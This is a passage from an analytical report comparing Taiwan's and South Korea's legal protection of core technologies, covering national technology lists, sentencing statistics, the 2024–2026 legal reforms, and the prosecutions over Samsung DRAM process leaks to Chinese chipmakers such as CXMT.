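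A technology qualifies for the list only if its leak abroad would significantly damage national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. It must also meet one of two conditions. The first is that Taiwan needs to control it because of an international agreement, national defence or the safety of critical infrastructure. The second is that it can help Taiwan develop a leading technology or greatly improve the competitiveness of an important industry. The second condition is broad enough to cover AI methods with no military use.

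The council sets the procedure after consulting other agencies, and the Executive Yuan sends the finished list to the legislature for its records. Legislators don't vote on it, although each new entry extends a crime punishable by at least three years in prison. The opposition legislator Chang Chi-lu had urged caution in defining "core". 趙 thinks the law delegates this power clearly enough to satisfy the constitution. South Korea's Constitutional Court was stricter about that country's original penalty clause.

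### From 22 entries to a proposed 46

The first list had 22 entries. Besides chips, it covered military radar for drones and missiles, satellites, agriculture, cyberdefence and post-quantum cryptography, or encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to Wang's *NSTC lists 22 technologies key to security*, the council called this a first phase, covering technologies in which Taiwan led or that urgently needed protection.

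Taiwan added ten more technologies to its protection list a year later. Chuang and Hsiao reported the additions in November 2024 in *Taiwan tightens tech export controls, adds 10 key technologies to protection list*, but the Executive Yuan issued its formal notice on 31 December, according to Academia Sinica (2025), Taiwan's national research academy. The notice names a government agency responsible for each technology.

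Sources disagree about when the list reached 42 entries. Chuang and Chan, in *Taiwan expands list of core national technologies to strengthen trade secret protection*, reported the increase from 32 in November 2025, and Chang, in *Taiwan's recent developments in trade secret protection*, also counts 42 at the end of that month. Other accounts date the 42-entry list to 13 February 2026. Most likely the council published the additions in November and the Executive Yuan issued the formal notice in February, much as happened the winter before. If so, courts would use the February date, because Article 3 covers only technologies that the Executive Yuan has announced. An engineer who copied one of the ten new technologies in December 2025 would probably have committed only an ordinary trade secret offence.

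On 11 November 2026 the council published a draft that would bring the total to 46. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (2026) reported that the draft would add four technologies and change six existing entries, and that the council expected to issue the final version by the end of the year. 台灣大紀元's *國科會擴大核心技術列管至46項 高階AI載板、無人機飛控入列* reports that the additions include low-orbit satellite communications, drone flight control, and high-end substrates for AI chips. A substrate is the small board that connects a chip to the rest of the machine.

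Taiwan's list would then have more than doubled in three years, while South Korea's grew from 69 to 79 in about five. Some of this difference is because Taiwan's list is newer. The council had planned to review Taiwan's list every three months, but so far the totals have changed about once a year. Yearly updates are quick for a state list but too slow for the most short-lived AI methods.

The Act requires regular reviews of the list, which could remove technologies as well as add them. 趙 treats a change to the list as a change of fact, not of law. On that view, a person who leaked a technology while it was listed could still be convicted after its removal. If removal prevented conviction, defendants would benefit from delay, which could defeat many prosecutions in a field where secrets quickly become outdated.

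### How the chip entry works

The best-known entry covers technology for making integrated circuits with processes of 14 nanometres and below, along with the key gases, chemicals and equipment. This entry is at issue in the TSMC prosecutions of 2025 and 2026.

The number sets an upper limit but no lower one, so a new 2-nanometre process falls under the entry from the first day of research without anyone having to amend the list. This is an advantage in an industry where the newest process is always the most valuable. The entry also comes to cover more technology over time, as South Korea's DRAM entry has.

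But the names of chip processes are partly marketing labels and no longer correspond to the size of any particular part of the circuit. TSMC's 12-nanometre process is a refined version of its 16-nanometre one, and the two share a great deal of know-how. Read literally, the entry covers the 12-nanometre process but not the 16-nanometre one, so a defendant who took files common to both could argue that the entry does not cover them.

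Because the entry includes gases, chemicals and equipment, it also covers suppliers, whose engineers often know a good deal about how a chipmaker runs its machines. Including equipment may have been easier for Taiwan than for South Korea, because a Taiwanese listing doesn't require equipment makers to submit their exports for review under the same law.

The Micron case, the law's most famous precedent, would probably have fallen outside the 14-nanometre entry, because Micron's DRAM at the time used larger circuits. Unless another entry applied, the engineers who took Micron's files would again have faced charges under the Trade Secrets Act, even though a Chinese state-backed company was waiting for the results. Any threshold that covers only the most advanced technology leaves out older technology that a rival may still badly want.

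### How the two countries' offences differ

South Korea and Taiwan both punish technology theft more severely when the offender intends the technology to be used abroad. Taiwan's penalty for this has the same three-year minimum that South Korea set for national core technologies. Unlike South Korea, Taiwan adds a more serious offence for people who act for a foreign state or an entity it controls.

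This foreign beneficiary may be the hardest thing to prove, because a recruiter can work through a consultancy or a new company, and an engineer may not know who is behind the offer. If prosecutors can't prove the link, they can charge the offence of intended use abroad, which has a minimum sentence of three years instead of five. The National Security Act doesn't cover theft by a Taiwanese rival for use in Taiwan, which carries at most five years. In South Korea, the maximum for domestic theft of industrial technology was ten years even before the latest reforms.

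Taiwan doesn't require prosecutors to prove a motive in core technology cases, and South Korea relaxed its own motive requirement only in July 2025. South Korea is stricter towards people who receive stolen technology, who can face a lesser charge if they were grossly negligent about its origin, whereas Taiwan requires proof that they actually knew.

Taiwanese prosecutors must also prove that a listed technology is a trade secret, the double test that Liu Yi-chun criticised. Lin Yu-hsiung, a law professor at National Taiwan University quoted in the same Taipei Times article, still saw the 2022 changes as a step towards protecting core technology. Because of the double test, otherwise lawful reverse engineering remains lawful in Taiwan even for a listed technology. According to Chambers, Taiwan's Supreme Court held in 2021 that taking a product apart is not in itself an improper way to obtain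 a secret, although stealing a prototype to take it apart is.

The largest difference for companies is that Taiwan's National Security Act doesn't require the owner of a listed technology to register it, set up protection zones, ask permission to export it or report a leak. Taiwan controls publicly funded research more tightly. Academia Sinica describes a separate scheme in which institutes must restrict participants, results and data on designated projects and let the funding agency inspect them. A related law requires some researchers to get approval before travelling to China.

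Taiwan's model would burden a private AI developer much less than South Korea's, but the state would know less about who holds the technology and how well they guard it. Prosecutors can open an economic espionage case without a complaint from the owner, but somebody has to tell them about the theft first. 趙 discusses a duty for companies to report thefts, which the 2022 amendments did not create.

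## South Korean courts' light sentences and the reforms of 2024 to 2026

South Korea has prosecuted technology leaks for much longer than Taiwan, so it has a longer record of sentences to compare with its statutes. For most of that time, few of the people convicted went to prison. Between January 2015 and January 2023, trial courts gave prison terms to 365 people for crimes related to technology leaks but suspended 292 of those terms (80%), which kept those people out of prison as long as they met set conditions. The other 73 went to prison, about nine a year. These figures come from a Supreme Prosecutors' Office study cited in Asia Economy's *Penalties for Industrial Technology Leakage as Espionage*.

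The 365 don't include people whom the courts acquitted or only fined, so the share of all defendants who went to prison was below 20%. In August 2023 the industry ministry said that 30% of core technology cases ended in acquittal and 54% in a suspended sentence, the Taipei Times reported, so at most 16% ended in prison. The two sources' figures are fairly consistent, since suspended sentences made up 77% of the ministry's cases that didn't end in acquittal. But the ministry was arguing for a tougher law at the time, and core technology cases are rare enough for a few verdicts to change the percentages.

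Seo Young-kyo, who chairs the National Assembly's judiciary committee and has co-sponsored a bill to raise the penalties, made a stronger claim in September 2026. She told the newspaper Segye Ilbo that the patent office's special police had sent 1,310 industrial spies to prosecutors and that none had received six months or more in prison. Her figure covers only one agency's suspects, some of whom may never have stood trial, so it doesn't measure sentencing nationwide. In July 2025, for example, a court sentenced a former Samsung Biologics employee to three years, according to Financial News' *Samsung Bio 'National Core Technology Leak' Former Employee Sentenced to 3 Years* (2025).

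### What the case counts measure

Several agencies count technology leaks, but not in the same way. The police announced 179 cases and 378 suspects for 2025, up from 123 cases and 267 suspects the year before, according to 비즈한국's *The Culprit is an Insider*. The police count cases in which they caught suspects, regardless of how courts later rule. Only 33 of the 179 cases involved a leak abroad, and eight involved national core technology.

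Insiders were responsible for 148 of the cases, or 83%. The victims were mostly small and medium-sized companies, which probably have less money for security than Samsung. The police brought 118 of the cases under the general trade secret law and 39 under ordinary criminal charges such as breach of trust. They used the Industrial Technology Protection Act in only 22, about one in eight. Statistics on "technology leaks" therefore mostly describe how South Korea handles ordinary trade secret theft and are weak evidence about its list of core technologies.

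The 2025 total was the highest since the police set up their National Office of Investigation in 2021, but it looks less dramatic beside older figures. Lee Gwan-joo reported in *Police Launch Special Crackdown on 'Industrial Technology Overseas Leakage Offenders'* that the police counted 135 cases in 2020 and 618 over five years. That is an average of about 124 a year, close to the 2024 total.

Some of the increase in 2025 probably came from more intensive policing. The police had found eight overseas cases by the end of June, according to Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025). They then began a 100-day crackdown on overseas leaks, and the year's total reached 33. The count may well rise again, because the police are adding 79 specialist staff for leaks in fields that include semiconductors and AI, according to 조's *기술유출 범죄 45%↑...경찰, 전담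 대응인력 79명 확충* (2026).

The National Intelligence Service, which counts only leaks abroad, detected 107 between 2021 and 2025, 31 of them involving national core technology, according to The Korea Herald's *Nearly 4 in 10 S. Korean industrial technology leaks involve semiconductors* (2026). Forty of the 107 involved semiconductors and 21 involved displays. The police counted a similar 103 overseas cases over five years, 66 of them linked to China. The two agencies may not be counting the same cases, since the intelligence service can detect a leak without the police ever having a suspect to arrest.

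The number of detected overseas leaks has changed much less than the police total. A study of acquittals, *기술유출 형사사건의 처리 실태와 개선 고려사항 논의* (2022), lists 97 attempts to leak technology abroad between 2017 and 2021, including 32 that involved core technology. Those figures probably belong to the same series as the intelligence service's. If so, the five-year total rose by about 10% and the number of core technology leaks hardly changed. South Korea detects about six overseas leaks of core technology each year, but the number of undetected leaks is unknown.

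Two other counts include crimes that have little to do with technology. Financial News (2026) obtained police figures for violations of the general trade secret law, which also covers trademarks. The intellectual property ministry's investigators sent 347 suspects to prosecutors in the first half of 2026, 32% more than a year earlier. These suspects include sellers of counterfeit goods, according to 서울신문's *기술 유출·탈취 등 지식재산 범죄 집중 단속…침해 사범 송치 32% 늘어* (2026).

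| Who counted | Period | What the count covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2025 | Technology leaks at home and abroad | 179 cases, 378 suspects |
| Police | 2020 to 2025 | Violations of the general trade secret law, including trademark cases | 556 cases, 1,356 suspects |
| National Intelligence Service | 2021 to 2025 | Leaks abroad | 107 cases, 31 involving core technology |
| Intellectual property ministry | First half of 2026 | Suspects sent to prosecutors, including for counterfeiting | 347 suspects |
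| Supreme Prosecutors' Office | January 2015 to January 2023 | Prison terms in trial courts for technology leaks | 365 people, 292 with suspended terms |

### Why sentences were light

The ministry blamed the acquittals mainly on what prosecutors had to prove about the defendant's intentions. The Industrial Technology Protection Act made an overseas leak what South Korean lawyers call a "purpose crime", so prosecutors had to show that the defendant's aim was foreign use. For many of the offences, they also had to show that the defendant sought an unjust profit or meant to harm the owner.

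To convict an engineer of taking documents for use abroad, prosecutors have to prove that the engineer intended that use when copying them. Suppose an engineer copies process documents in March, resigns in May and joins a Chinese chipmaker in July. The engineer can say that the copies were for private study, or for a job in South Korea that fell through. Unless prosecutors find evidence such as messages to a recruiter, they may have little more than the order of events to show intent.

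The ministry said the same requirement led to the suspended sentences. That connection is less clear, because courts suspend sentences only after a conviction. One possible explanation is that prosecutors who could prove the leak but not its foreign purpose had to settle for the domestic offence, which had no minimum term.

Judges were unlikely to solve this problem by interpreting the law broadly, so if the purpose requirement was too strict, parliament had to change it. In May 2025 the Supreme Court rejected prosecutors' appeal in a case under an old version of the Act, repeating that courts may not stretch the words of a criminal statute to a defendant's disadvantage (*2024도21051*, 2025).

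The rules on suspended sentences also made prison easy to avoid. South Korea's Criminal Act lets a judge suspend a prison term of three years or less, and three years is the minimum for leaking a national core technology abroad. A judge could therefore convict an engineer of the most serious offence in the Industrial Technology Protection Act, impose the minimum term and suspend it. Taiwan has the same minimum, but prison is harder to avoid there because its courts can suspend only shorter terms. A country that copies the minimum sentence should first check its own suspension rules.

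Judges often treat a clean record as a reason for leniency, and most people who leak technology probably have one. They are engineers and managers with long careers, and a conviction for leaking secrets would make it hard to get another job with access to secrets. Leniency for first offenders therefore benefits nearly everyone who commits this crime, and it would benefit nearly all AI researchers who leaked secrets too.

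Courts also have trouble putting a value on the damage. The owner still has the technology after the theft, and the loss depends on what a rival does with it, perhaps years later. Estimates based on research costs, the rival's savings or lost future sales can differ widely. National estimates vary too. Seo put the cumulative loss at 56 trillion won, more than twice the intelligence service's figure for the years since 2018. By July 2025, the police were working with the ministry for small businesses on a project to assess damage, according to Financial News. They were also asking the patent office whether leaked technology had still been secret.

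Finally, the sentencing guidelines recommended much less than the law allowed. The Supreme Court's Sentencing Commission publishes a recommended range of sentences for each type of crime. Judges can depart from the range but must explain why. In 2023, according to Asia Economy, the basic range for leaks abroad was one year to three and a half years, and the aggravated range went up to six years, against a statutory maximum of 15 years or more.

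The sentencing guidelines were also older than the toughest penalty. The Supreme Court of Korea's *Chapter 17 Crimes Related to Intellectual Property* (2012) put technology leaks in the same chapter as patent, trademark and copyright infringement. The sentencing commission amended the chapter in 2017, two years before parliament set a three-year minimum sentence for core technology leaks. As a result, the basic range for leaks abroad began at one year, a third of that minimum, and judges could suspend nearly any sentence within the range.

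### The 2024 sentencing guidelines

The commission changed the guidelines first because it could do so without parliament. It proposed new ranges in January 2024, announced them in March and applied them from July. The highest recommended term rose from six years to nine for leaks within South Korea and from nine to 15 for leaks abroad, according to The Chosunilbo's *S. Korean top court toughened punishment against tech theft* (2024). The new maximum for leaking national core technology abroad is 18 years.

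KED Global's *Tech spies face tougher Korean penalties* (2024) described the new 18-year maximum as triple the old penalty, but it is only double the old maximum of nine years reported by The Chosunilbo. The difference probably comes from a general rule in the guidelines that lets judges exceed the top of the aggravated range by up to half when serious aggravating factors clearly outnumber mitigating ones. The old range ended at six years, or nine with this increase. The new maximum of 18 seems to include the increase already, so the like-for-like comparison is with nine years, which means the maximum doubled.

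Few defendants are likely to receive sentences near 18 years, but the change for first offenders should affect many more of them. According to Data Center Dynamics, the new guidelines discourage the leniency toward people with no earlier convictions that had helped keep many engineers out of prison. In its *2025 sentencing guidelines* (2025), the commission also made the crime more prominent by adding "technology infringement" to the title of the chapter that used to mention only intellectual property.

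A Chosunilbo editorial called the change "still not enough." The guidelines did nothing about the 30% of cases that, by the ministry's count, ended in acquittal, since they only advise judges on the sentence after a conviction. They may have made the purpose requirement more important, because a defendant now gains more by casting doubt on the foreign purpose. In the same period, a Supreme Court ruling lowered the burden of proof in trade secret cases, according to Managing IP.

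There don't yet seem to be any official totals for sentences under the new guidelines, and they would be hard to interpret this early. The guidelines apply to prosecutions brought since July 2024, and South Korean technology cases can take many years. In September 2025 the Supreme Court sent part of the case against a researcher accused of leaking solar cell technology in December 2014 back to a lower court (*2022도7718*, 2025).

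The recent cases are mixed. *Former SK Hanik Employee Who Stole Trade Secrets* (Baek, 2026) reported in August 2026 that an appeal court had upheld an 18-month prison term for an engineer who stole secrets from the memory maker SK hynix to get a job with a Huawei subsidiary. But in April 2026 the Supreme Court rejected prosecutors' appeals over one defendant and a company, and sent two other defendants' cases back to the lower court on the defendants' own appeals (*2025도21522*, 2026). In January, a court interpreted trade secret law more broadly, in prosecutors' favor, for cases where accomplices share secrets, according to Financial News' *Is Stealing Technology the End of It?* (2026). These rulings are too few to show whether the share of suspended sentences has fallen from 80%.

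### Knowledge in place of purpose

Parliament loosened the purpose requirement in an amendment to the Industrial Technology Protection Act that took effect on 22 July 2025. When technology is leaked abroad, prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant knew it would be used there, not that foreign use was the aim.

The change helps prosecutors most when the engineer already has a job abroad. In the earlier example, the engineer who hands over the documents in July plainly knows the new employer will use them abroad, whatever the reason for copying them in March. The change helps less if the police catch someone with copied files and no job offer, because prosecutors still have to show that the person expected the files to end up abroad.

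The amendment also removed the motive requirement from two related offences. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that people who introduce, arrange or encourage a leak wanted an unjust profit or knew that the leak would harm the owner. They also no longer have to prove that employees who refuse to return or delete files intended harm.

The rule on brokers may be the more useful of the two because one recruiter can arrange many moves. 비즈한국 reported that in 2025 the police froze about 2.34 billion won belonging to suspects who had taken commissions for moving key semiconductor staff abroad. A foreign AI company that wants a competitor's methods could use the same kind of broker.

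The lower standard of proof carries some risk for honest employees. A researcher who takes a job abroad knows that the new employer will use their skills there. The Act still requires an improper act, such as theft or a breach of a duty of confidentiality, so taking general experience abroad remains legal. But the purpose requirement also protected people who had carelessly kept old files. Without it, their legal risk depends more on how clearly the list and the employment contract define what is secret.

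The amendment raised the maximum fine for leaking core technology abroad from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion won (about $4.8 million), and the maximum for other industrial technology to 3 billion won. In civil cases, courts can now award five times the loss instead of three, but this doesn't help a company that can't prove how much it lost.

Confiscating the offender's earnings avoids that problem, because a salary is much easier to measure than the harm to a company. In 2024 the police recovered 6.5 billion won in proceeds from technology leaks, including salaries and living expenses, according to Financial News. An engineer considering a foreign offer might worry more about losing the entire new salary than about a maximum sentence that courts hardly ever impose.

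Neither the fines nor the knowledge rule applies to leaks before 22 July 2025. Since most leaks are discovered some time after they happen, courts will probably keep deciding cases under the old purpose requirement for several more years.

### The foreign espionage offence

The most publicised reform, Article 98-2 of the Criminal Act, may affect the fewest technology cases. The National Assembly added it on 26 February 2026, and it took effect on 13 September. It applies to people who search for, collect, disclose, pass on or broker state secrets under the direction or inducement of a foreign country or equivalent organisation, or in other communication with one. The penalty is three to 30 years in prison, according to *Beyond North Korea, Seoul's spy law targets tech theft* (Moon, 2026).

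The older offence in Article 98 covered only spying for North Korea, and military cases did much to discredit it. Lee (2026) reports in *Ruling party proposes expanding spy law beyond 'enemy state'* that supporters of reform often cited the case of a former employee of the military's intelligence command, who was accused of giving a Chinese national a list of undercover agents. Prosecutors had to charge him under a law on military secrets instead. Lee also writes that intelligence officials supported the change as a way to protect semiconductor and AI technology.

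The conservative People Power Party had called for the reform for years, while the Democratic Party was cautious. By 2026 the Democratic Party was in power and sponsored the bill, and the People Power Party filibustered the package of Criminal Act amendments that included it.

#### Whether core technology is a state secret

The new article doesn't define "state secret", and lawyers disagree about whether the term covers a company's technology. Moon thinks the definition might be quite narrow. Designating a technology as a national core technology doesn't make it a state secret, so prosecutors have to prove separately that it is one.

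The law firm Yoon & Yang reads the term more broadly in *Espionage Law Amendment in 70 Years* (2026). It starts from a 1997 Supreme Court decision on South Korea's National Security Act. Under that decision, a state secret is information that isn't publicly known, has real value as a secret and could endanger national security if disclosed. The firm thinks this definition could include national core technologies, strategic technologies and even some trade secrets of comparable importance.

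The 1997 test fits some core technologies well. Possible harm to national security is part of the definition of a core technology, so the ministry has already considered something close to the court's last condition. But the ministry has also listed technologies largely for economic reasons, and it is unlikely that every confidential document in a DRAM factory is a state secret. Courts will more likely look at the particular information in each case.

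The history of the reform also slightly favours the narrow reading. In 2023 the legislator Im Byeong-heon proposed adding leaks of industrial technology abroad to Article 98 by name, according to Asia Economy. Such leaks would then have carried the same penalties as spying for North Korea, from seven years in prison to death. The law parliament passed three years later mentions only state secrets. A defence lawyer could argue that legislators knew how to include industrial technology and chose not to, and the Supreme Court's strict reading of criminal statutes would support that argument.

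Yoon & Yang, a law firm that advises companies on compliance, has some reason to stress the risks. Its warning still matters in practice because an espionage investigation could ruin an engineer's career, even if courts later choose the narrow reading. The firm says the intelligence service has announced that it will treat unauthorised disclosures of sensitive information as serious espionage. It advises foreign-owned companies to review what they report to their head offices and share with overseas affiliates.

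#### Foreign companies and allies

Most engineers who leak technology hand it to a company, and Article 98-2 doesn't expressly mention private foreign companies. Moon writes that investigators and courts will have to decide whether it covers them. A company that a foreign government owns and directs might be an "equivalent organisation", but an ordinary competitor probably isn't. Prosecutors could also try to show that a government was behind the company's request, but they would need evidence from abroad and may never get it.

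Taiwan's economic espionage offence is clearer because it names state-controlled organisations and doesn't require a state secret. South Korea still has no real equivalent. Its Industrial Technology Protection Act already sets the same three-year minimum sentence for leaking core technology abroad as Article 98-2 sets for espionage, and prosecutors using the Act don't need to prove a state secret or a foreign government's involvement. They would therefore have little reason to charge espionage unless the secret wasn't listed as core technology or they wanted the stigma of the word "spy".

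It is also unclear whether the new offence covers spying for allied countries. Yoon & Yang say that a change to Article 104 excludes activities involving allies, so that South Korea can share information with friendly states. Reuters says that the offence covers all foreign countries (*South Korea's expanded espionage law takes effect*, AsiaOne, 2026). Article 104 originally extended this chapter of the Criminal Act to acts committed against South Korea's allies, so the exclusion may mean only that Article 98-2 doesn't protect an ally's secrets. On that reading, an engineer who passed a South Korean state secret to the United States government could still be guilty. This matters for AI because many of the companies that might recruit South Korean researchers are American.

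Two days before the law took effect, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was asked whether it was aimed at China. She said that China requires its companies to follow international rules and laws when they cooperate abroad, and that all countries should protect normal investment and provide a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. The law names no country, but China accounts for most of the overseas leaks that South Korean police have detected, so Chinese companies are likely to be affected most.

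### A bill for industrial spies

Some legislators want a law specifically against industrial espionage. Park Gyun-taek of the Democratic Party is the lead sponsor of a special act to punish industrial spies more severely, and Seo has promised to get it passed. The bill had not yet come to a vote in early November 2026.

Yang Young-jun, a lawyer at Kim & Chang who supports the bill, told Segye Ilbo that one comprehensive law should replace the present patchwork (배, 2026, *양영준 김앤장 변호사 “미국은 30년 전에 산업스파이법 마련, 우리도 마련해야*). Yang points out that the United States has had an economic espionage law for thirty years. The complaint about a patchwork is fair, since prosecutors may now have to choose among four or more statutes for the theft of one chip process. But the bill would add another statute to that list unless it repeals some of the older offences.

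Kang Ki-joong, who leads an association of industrial security experts, also supports the bill. Kang told Bae that people who leak technology should fear passing the label of spy down to their descendants. The association began at the intelligence service's suggestion, and its members include Samsung, SK, Hyundai, LG and Hanwha. These companies would gain from harsher punishment of departing employees. The interviews, which ran under the heading "why the industrial spy law is needed", contain little about the employees' views.

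Park Kyo-sun, a managing partner at Shin & Kim, supports heavier penalties but told 배 that preventing theft matters most. Park said a country can recover a stolen Buddhist statue, but there is no real point in getting technology back. On this view, prison terms help only if they deter potential thieves, who had little reason to expect prison under the older South Korean sentencing figures.

The supporters also disagree with other lawyers about whether penalties should depend on the type of technology. Lee Myung-soo, a managing partner at Yoon & Yang, told 배 that the law should distinguish between types of spies but not types of technology. Lee also expects the bill to give victim companies a larger role in trials. If parliament followed Lee's suggestion about technology literally, the official lists would still determine who has to register and ask permission to export, but not how long a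 thief could spend in prison. That might suit AI developers, whose newest methods are unlikely to be on any list when someone steals them.

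## South Korean prosecutions over leaks to China, 2023 to 2026

The best-known recent cases concern Chinese companies' efforts to make DRAM. In June 2023 prosecutors in Suwon charged Choi Jinseog, a former executive at Samsung and what is now SK hynix, with using Samsung's secrets to plan a chip factory in Xi'an, close to Samsung's plant there. They alleged that Choi obtained the plant's layout and the engineering data for its clean rooms in 2018 and 2019. The expected investment fell through and nobody built the factory. Choi denied the charges, and his lawyer argued that clean rooms follow public engineering standards.

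Choi had meanwhile founded another company, Chengdu Gaozhen, with money from the city of Chengdu. In September 2024 Seoul police arrested Choi again, together with a former Samsung researcher surnamed Oh. They accused the two of giving the company Samsung's 20-nanometre-class DRAM process, and prosecutors filed charges later that month. Police said Chengdu Gaozhen produced test chips in April 2022, far sooner than a new memory maker normally could. They also said the plant stopped operating during their investigation, before it reached mass production. These are allegations, and speed alone is weak evidence of theft when a company has hired many experienced engineers.

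### Kim and the storage server

The larger group of cases involves ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a DRAM maker based in Hefei. Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process is a national core technology. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) on it and in 2016 became the first company to develop it, according to *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), an article based on JoongAng Ilbo reporting.

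A former Samsung department head surnamed Kim joined CXMT in 2016, the year the company started. Prosecutors accused Kim of bringing it data on seven key processes and documents on deposition, the step that coats a wafer with thin layers of material. Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025) mentions a reward of hundreds of millions of won, while Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China'* mentions tens of billions.

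Kim also faced charges over design drawings from Eugene Technology, a South Korean maker of deposition equipment. A former Eugene employee surnamed Bang helped, and the group put the drawings on a shared network storage server. The news site Bizhankook describes what appears to be the same case under changed names. In its account, the former head of DRAM development at CXMT planned around 2022 to use a Chinese firm's money to develop a chipmaking furnace.

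Investigators discovered the DRAM leak while searching for the equipment drawings. On a seized server, 채 writes, they found a presentation file with photographs of Samsung's "process recipe plan" for 18-nanometre DRAM. Such a plan lists the steps for making a chip in order, with the machine and conditions for each. 채 dates the breakthrough to 2022, while Asia Business Daily reports that the case began in May 2023, when the National Intelligence Service asked prosecutors to investigate. Kim had joined CXMT at least six years before either date.

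Prosecutors detained and indicted Kim in 2024 under the Industrial Technology Protection Act and the general trade secret law. In February 2025 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Kim to seven years in prison and a fine of 200 million won (about $140,000). On 23 July the Seoul High Court cut the prison term to six years and kept the fine. It left unchanged Bang's sentence of two and a half years, the year and a half given to another former employee of the equipment maker, and the remaining defendants' suspended sentences.

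The High Court reduced Kim's term because Kim had cooperated with prosecutors and, according to Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*, had not directly taken part in leaking some of Samsung's core technology. Kim's conviction therefore doesn't establish that Kim personally took the whole DRAM recipe to China.

### The Supreme Court separates taking, sharing and using

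On 15 January 2026 the Supreme Court overturned part of the High Court's judgment (case 2025도13231 in Korean Law Demystified's *Trade Secret Crimes*, 2026). The lower courts had convicted the defendants of using trade secrets abroad because they uploaded the files to the storage server, but had acquitted them of acquiring and disclosing the same secrets. The courts reasoned that people who pass files around within a group are only preparing to use them.

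The Supreme Court decided that disclosing, acquiring and using confidential technology are three separate crimes. *Supreme Court raises criminal stakes in Samsung chip tech leak* (Moon, 2026) explains that a person who hands confidential drawings to a colleague who hasn't seen them commits unlawful disclosure, and the colleague who receives them commits unlawful acquisition. Anyone who then uses the technology commits a further offence. The court relied on Article 18 of the general trade secret law, which lists the three acts separately.

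On the same day, the Supreme Court (대법원, 2026) applied this reasoning to a case with seven defendants and also sent it back to the High Court. Prosecutors had accused the defendants of using a South Korean company's secrets to develop a part for machines that test camera modules, working with two Chinese companies.

The ruling should help prosecutors most when they can't prove that anybody used the technology. Evidence of use is usually inside a foreign factory, where South Korean police can't search, but evidence that one engineer sent a file to another may be on a phone or server in South Korea.

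In Kim's case it made little difference to the punishment. On 2 April 2026 prosecutors asked the High Court for 20 years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Seek 20-Year Prison Term for Former Samsung Manager*. Kim's lawyer replied that Kim had worked only in production plants, that CXMT had shut Kim out of development and eventually dismissed him, and that Kim had helped identify the accomplices. The lawyer's account of Kim's role is hard to reconcile with 채's description of Kim as CXMT's first head of development.

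On 23 April the High Court convicted Kim of the additional offences and imposed a prison sentence of six years and four months, with the same fine. It gave Bang three more months in prison and another employee a suspended two-month sentence. The law firm Yoon & Yang (Hwawoo in Korean) had written that the Supreme Court's reasoning permits stricter sanctions, though so far it has added four months to Kim's term. The newspaper Segye Ilbo considered even the longer sentence meagre. 유 (2026) reported in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”* that 90% of the public wanted harsher punishment.

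### The handwritten recipe

The photographs showed that someone had copied Samsung's recipe. Prosecutors say it was an engineer surnamed Park, who had worked on the 18-nanometre process at Samsung and wrote the process information by hand on twelve notebook pages in September 2016, before leaving the company. If those pages held the entire recipe of more than 600 steps, each page held about fifty. Copying by hand leaves no download record, and software that watches for unusual file transfers can't detect it.

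Prosecutors say the copying was part of a written plan called Project Hefei. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, which draws on the South Korean outlet NoCut News, gives the alleged timetable:

- obtain Samsung's recipe by September 2016
- recruit key Samsung engineers by October 2016
- finish research and development in July 2017
- make 10,000 wafers a month from August 2018

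CXMT's own first recipe had 536 steps. At a hearing on 1 October 2026, prosecutors said the number rose to 615 after the company recruited a specialist in ion implanters, machines that shoot charged atoms into a wafer to change how it conducts electricity. 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*, doesn't name the specialist, but 채 links the 615-step version to Park's arrival, so the specialist was probably Park. The order of the steps hardly changed after the 615-step version.

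Prosecutors charged ten people over the 18-nanometre process during 2025 and announced the whole case in December. The defendants include Yang, who succeeded Kim as head of development. Prosecutors allege that Yang and two colleagues each earned between 1.5 billion and 3 billion won at CXMT over four to six years, or three to five times their Samsung salaries. Kim's fine of 200 million won was small compared with these alleged earnings.

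Park is not on trial. According to 채, Park is hiding in China and is the subject of an Interpol red notice, a request to police worldwide to find and arrest someone. South Korean courts have therefore never heard from the person prosecutors consider most important to the leak. After Kim's arrest, Park reportedly told a colleague that the paper printouts seemed to be causing the trouble, and complained that someone had taken photographs despite being told not to.

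### Jeon's confession and sentence

That colleague, Jeon, was the first of the ten to be sentenced. Jeon had spent 28 years at Samsung estimating how much chip factories would need to spend on equipment, though Reuters called Jeon a former researcher. Jeon left in 2015, joined CXMT in August 2016 and almost immediately helped present Project Hefei to its executives.

On 22 April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Jeon to seven years. It found that the leaked data was a national core technology, and that Jeon had conspired with others and used the technology knowing it had leaked from Samsung. In Jeon's favour, the court doubted whether Samsung had paid its staff enough in return for keeping its secrets. This consideration rarely comes up in arguments for harsher laws.

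Jeon denied everything at the first trial, then confessed on appeal and apologised to Samsung. On 22 October the Seoul High Court reduced the sentence to five years, because Jeon had gathered information about equipment spending but had not worked directly on development, and was testifying in the other CXMT trials. Prosecutors and the defence then had seven days to appeal to the Supreme Court.

Kim and Jeon worked more as managers than as process engineers, which is partly why both received shorter terms on appeal. Their sentences are still severe by South Korean standards, since judges had suspended most prison terms for technology leaks. They are probably also more severe than the law required, because Park's alleged copying took place three years before parliament set a minimum term for leaking core technology abroad.

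Jeon's testimony is the most detailed account of what happened inside CXMT. Jeon called the company's first recipe poor and was "100% certain" that the better one was Samsung's, because of a decision CXMT made in 2018. It spent about 1.5 trillion won on a "one-pass" investment, ordering all the equipment for its target output at once. Jeon told the court that no company would take this risk without a recipe that was certain to work.

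Jeon inferred this from a purchasing decision, and also told the court that they knew nothing about the 18-nanometre process and had experience only down to 40 nanometres. Asked about the earlier jump from 536 steps to 615, Jeon admitted only to having suspected a leak. Jeon also had a reason to say what prosecutors wanted to hear, and the High Court did reward the cooperation. But some of the testimony concerns things Jeon saw or heard directly, such as a senior colleague ordering special security for the new recipe.

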